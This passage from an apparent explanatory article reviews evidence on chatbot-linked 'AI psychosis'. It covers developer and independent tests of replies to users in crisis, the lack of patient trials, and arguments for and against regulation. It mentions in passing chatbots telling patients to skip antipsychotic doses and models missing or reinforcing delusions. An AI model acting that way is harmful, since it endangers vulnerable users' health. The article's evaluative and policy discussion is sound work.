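One of the new tests covers users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates should be higher than in ordinary use. Language models grade the replies, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*. This lets OpenAI test thousands of replies, but it doesn't show how those replies affect patients.

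In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* presented an open test, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and supporting someone else as well as emergencies. That month, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in serious situations where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. This is often the case with delusions. A man who asks how to contact a space agency, for example, has not requested anything dangerous. But the comparison covered high-risk conversations in general, so it is only indirect evidence about delusions.

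In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, including psychosis and mania, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Models could also easily miss a delusion that grows slowly out of a philosophical discussion.

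Detecting a crisis helps little if nobody can act in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny group reviewing millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep up. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends safeguards that need no diagnosis, such as prompts to take a break or go to sleep after intensive chatbot use. These would probably be easier to get right than judging whether a message is delusional.

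Safeguards can also backfire. *The Parallel Consultation* reviews interviews with people who used chatbots, some of whom felt rejected when a chatbot referred them elsewhere at their lowest point. One began to censor what they told the chatbot. A patient who learns which words trigger a warning may stop using them.

### What has been tested on patients

No trial has tested any of these measures on patients with AI psychosis. The evidence for restricting access comes from case reports, and *The Parallel Consultation* describes the advice to do so as expert opinion, not yet shown to improve psychiatric outcomes. Developers have tested their safeguards on conversations but have not tracked patients' symptoms.

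The best-tested part of the 19-year-old's treatment was the switch to a long-acting antipsychotic injection. There is good evidence that such injections reduce relapse, but Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that there is none yet for patients whose chatbots told them to skip doses. Researchers have also tested some chatbots as treatments. *The Parallel Consultation* cites a review of 29 randomised trials in which chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy moderately reduced symptoms of depression. The participants had depression or anxiety, not psychosis, and the chatbots followed set protocols, so we can conclude little from these trials about ChatGPT and delusions.

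Testing a digital safety plan properly would take many patients. If 40% of patients relapsed within a year under ordinary care and a plan reduced this to 25%, a randomised trial would need about 150 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Vanderbilt's recent rate of about one recorded case a month, one hospital would need 25 years to find 300 patients. If clinicians found ten times as many cases by asking routine questions, it would need two and a half years.

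### The case for regulation

Østergaard doesn't think governments should wait that long. In a statement that Healthcare in Europe (2026) published on 25 February, he objected that companies decide for themselves whether their chatbots are safe enough. He thinks there is enough evidence to call this too risky, and he wants regulation "at a central level". He cites social media as a warning, because it had global reach for 20 years before countries began to regulate its effects on young people's mental health.

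Opponents of regulation can cite his own admission to Aarhus University that a causal link is difficult to prove. If nobody knows how many people chatbots make ill, a regulator can't tell whether a rule prevents more harm than it causes, and strict rules could take useful support away from people who will never become psychotic. Carlbring and Andersson's history of delusions supports the objection, since patients also built delusions around radio and television. Regulators might also struggle to keep up. According to Psychiatric News, Shen and colleagues thought ChatGPT was changing too fast for peer-reviewed research to assess its current state, though they still wanted policymakers to consider stronger oversight.

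This is a good argument against banning chatbots or prescribing their replies in detail. It is much weaker against requiring companies to test their products and report harm, which would help supply the missing evidence. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* proposes evaluation before release, monitoring afterwards and reports of adverse events. A company could meet these requirements even if it changed its model often. The comparison with radio and television is also imperfect, because neither could tell a particular patient to refuse his medicine.

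As of 25 October 2026, 16 American states had a total of 18 laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots, according to a page published by the app maker Veisund (Moen, 2026). Twelve of the laws cover companion chatbots and require companies to refer users in crisis to help and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. Such a disclosure would have done little to help Shah and Morrin's patient, who knew he was talking to an AI and took that as a sign that he was special.
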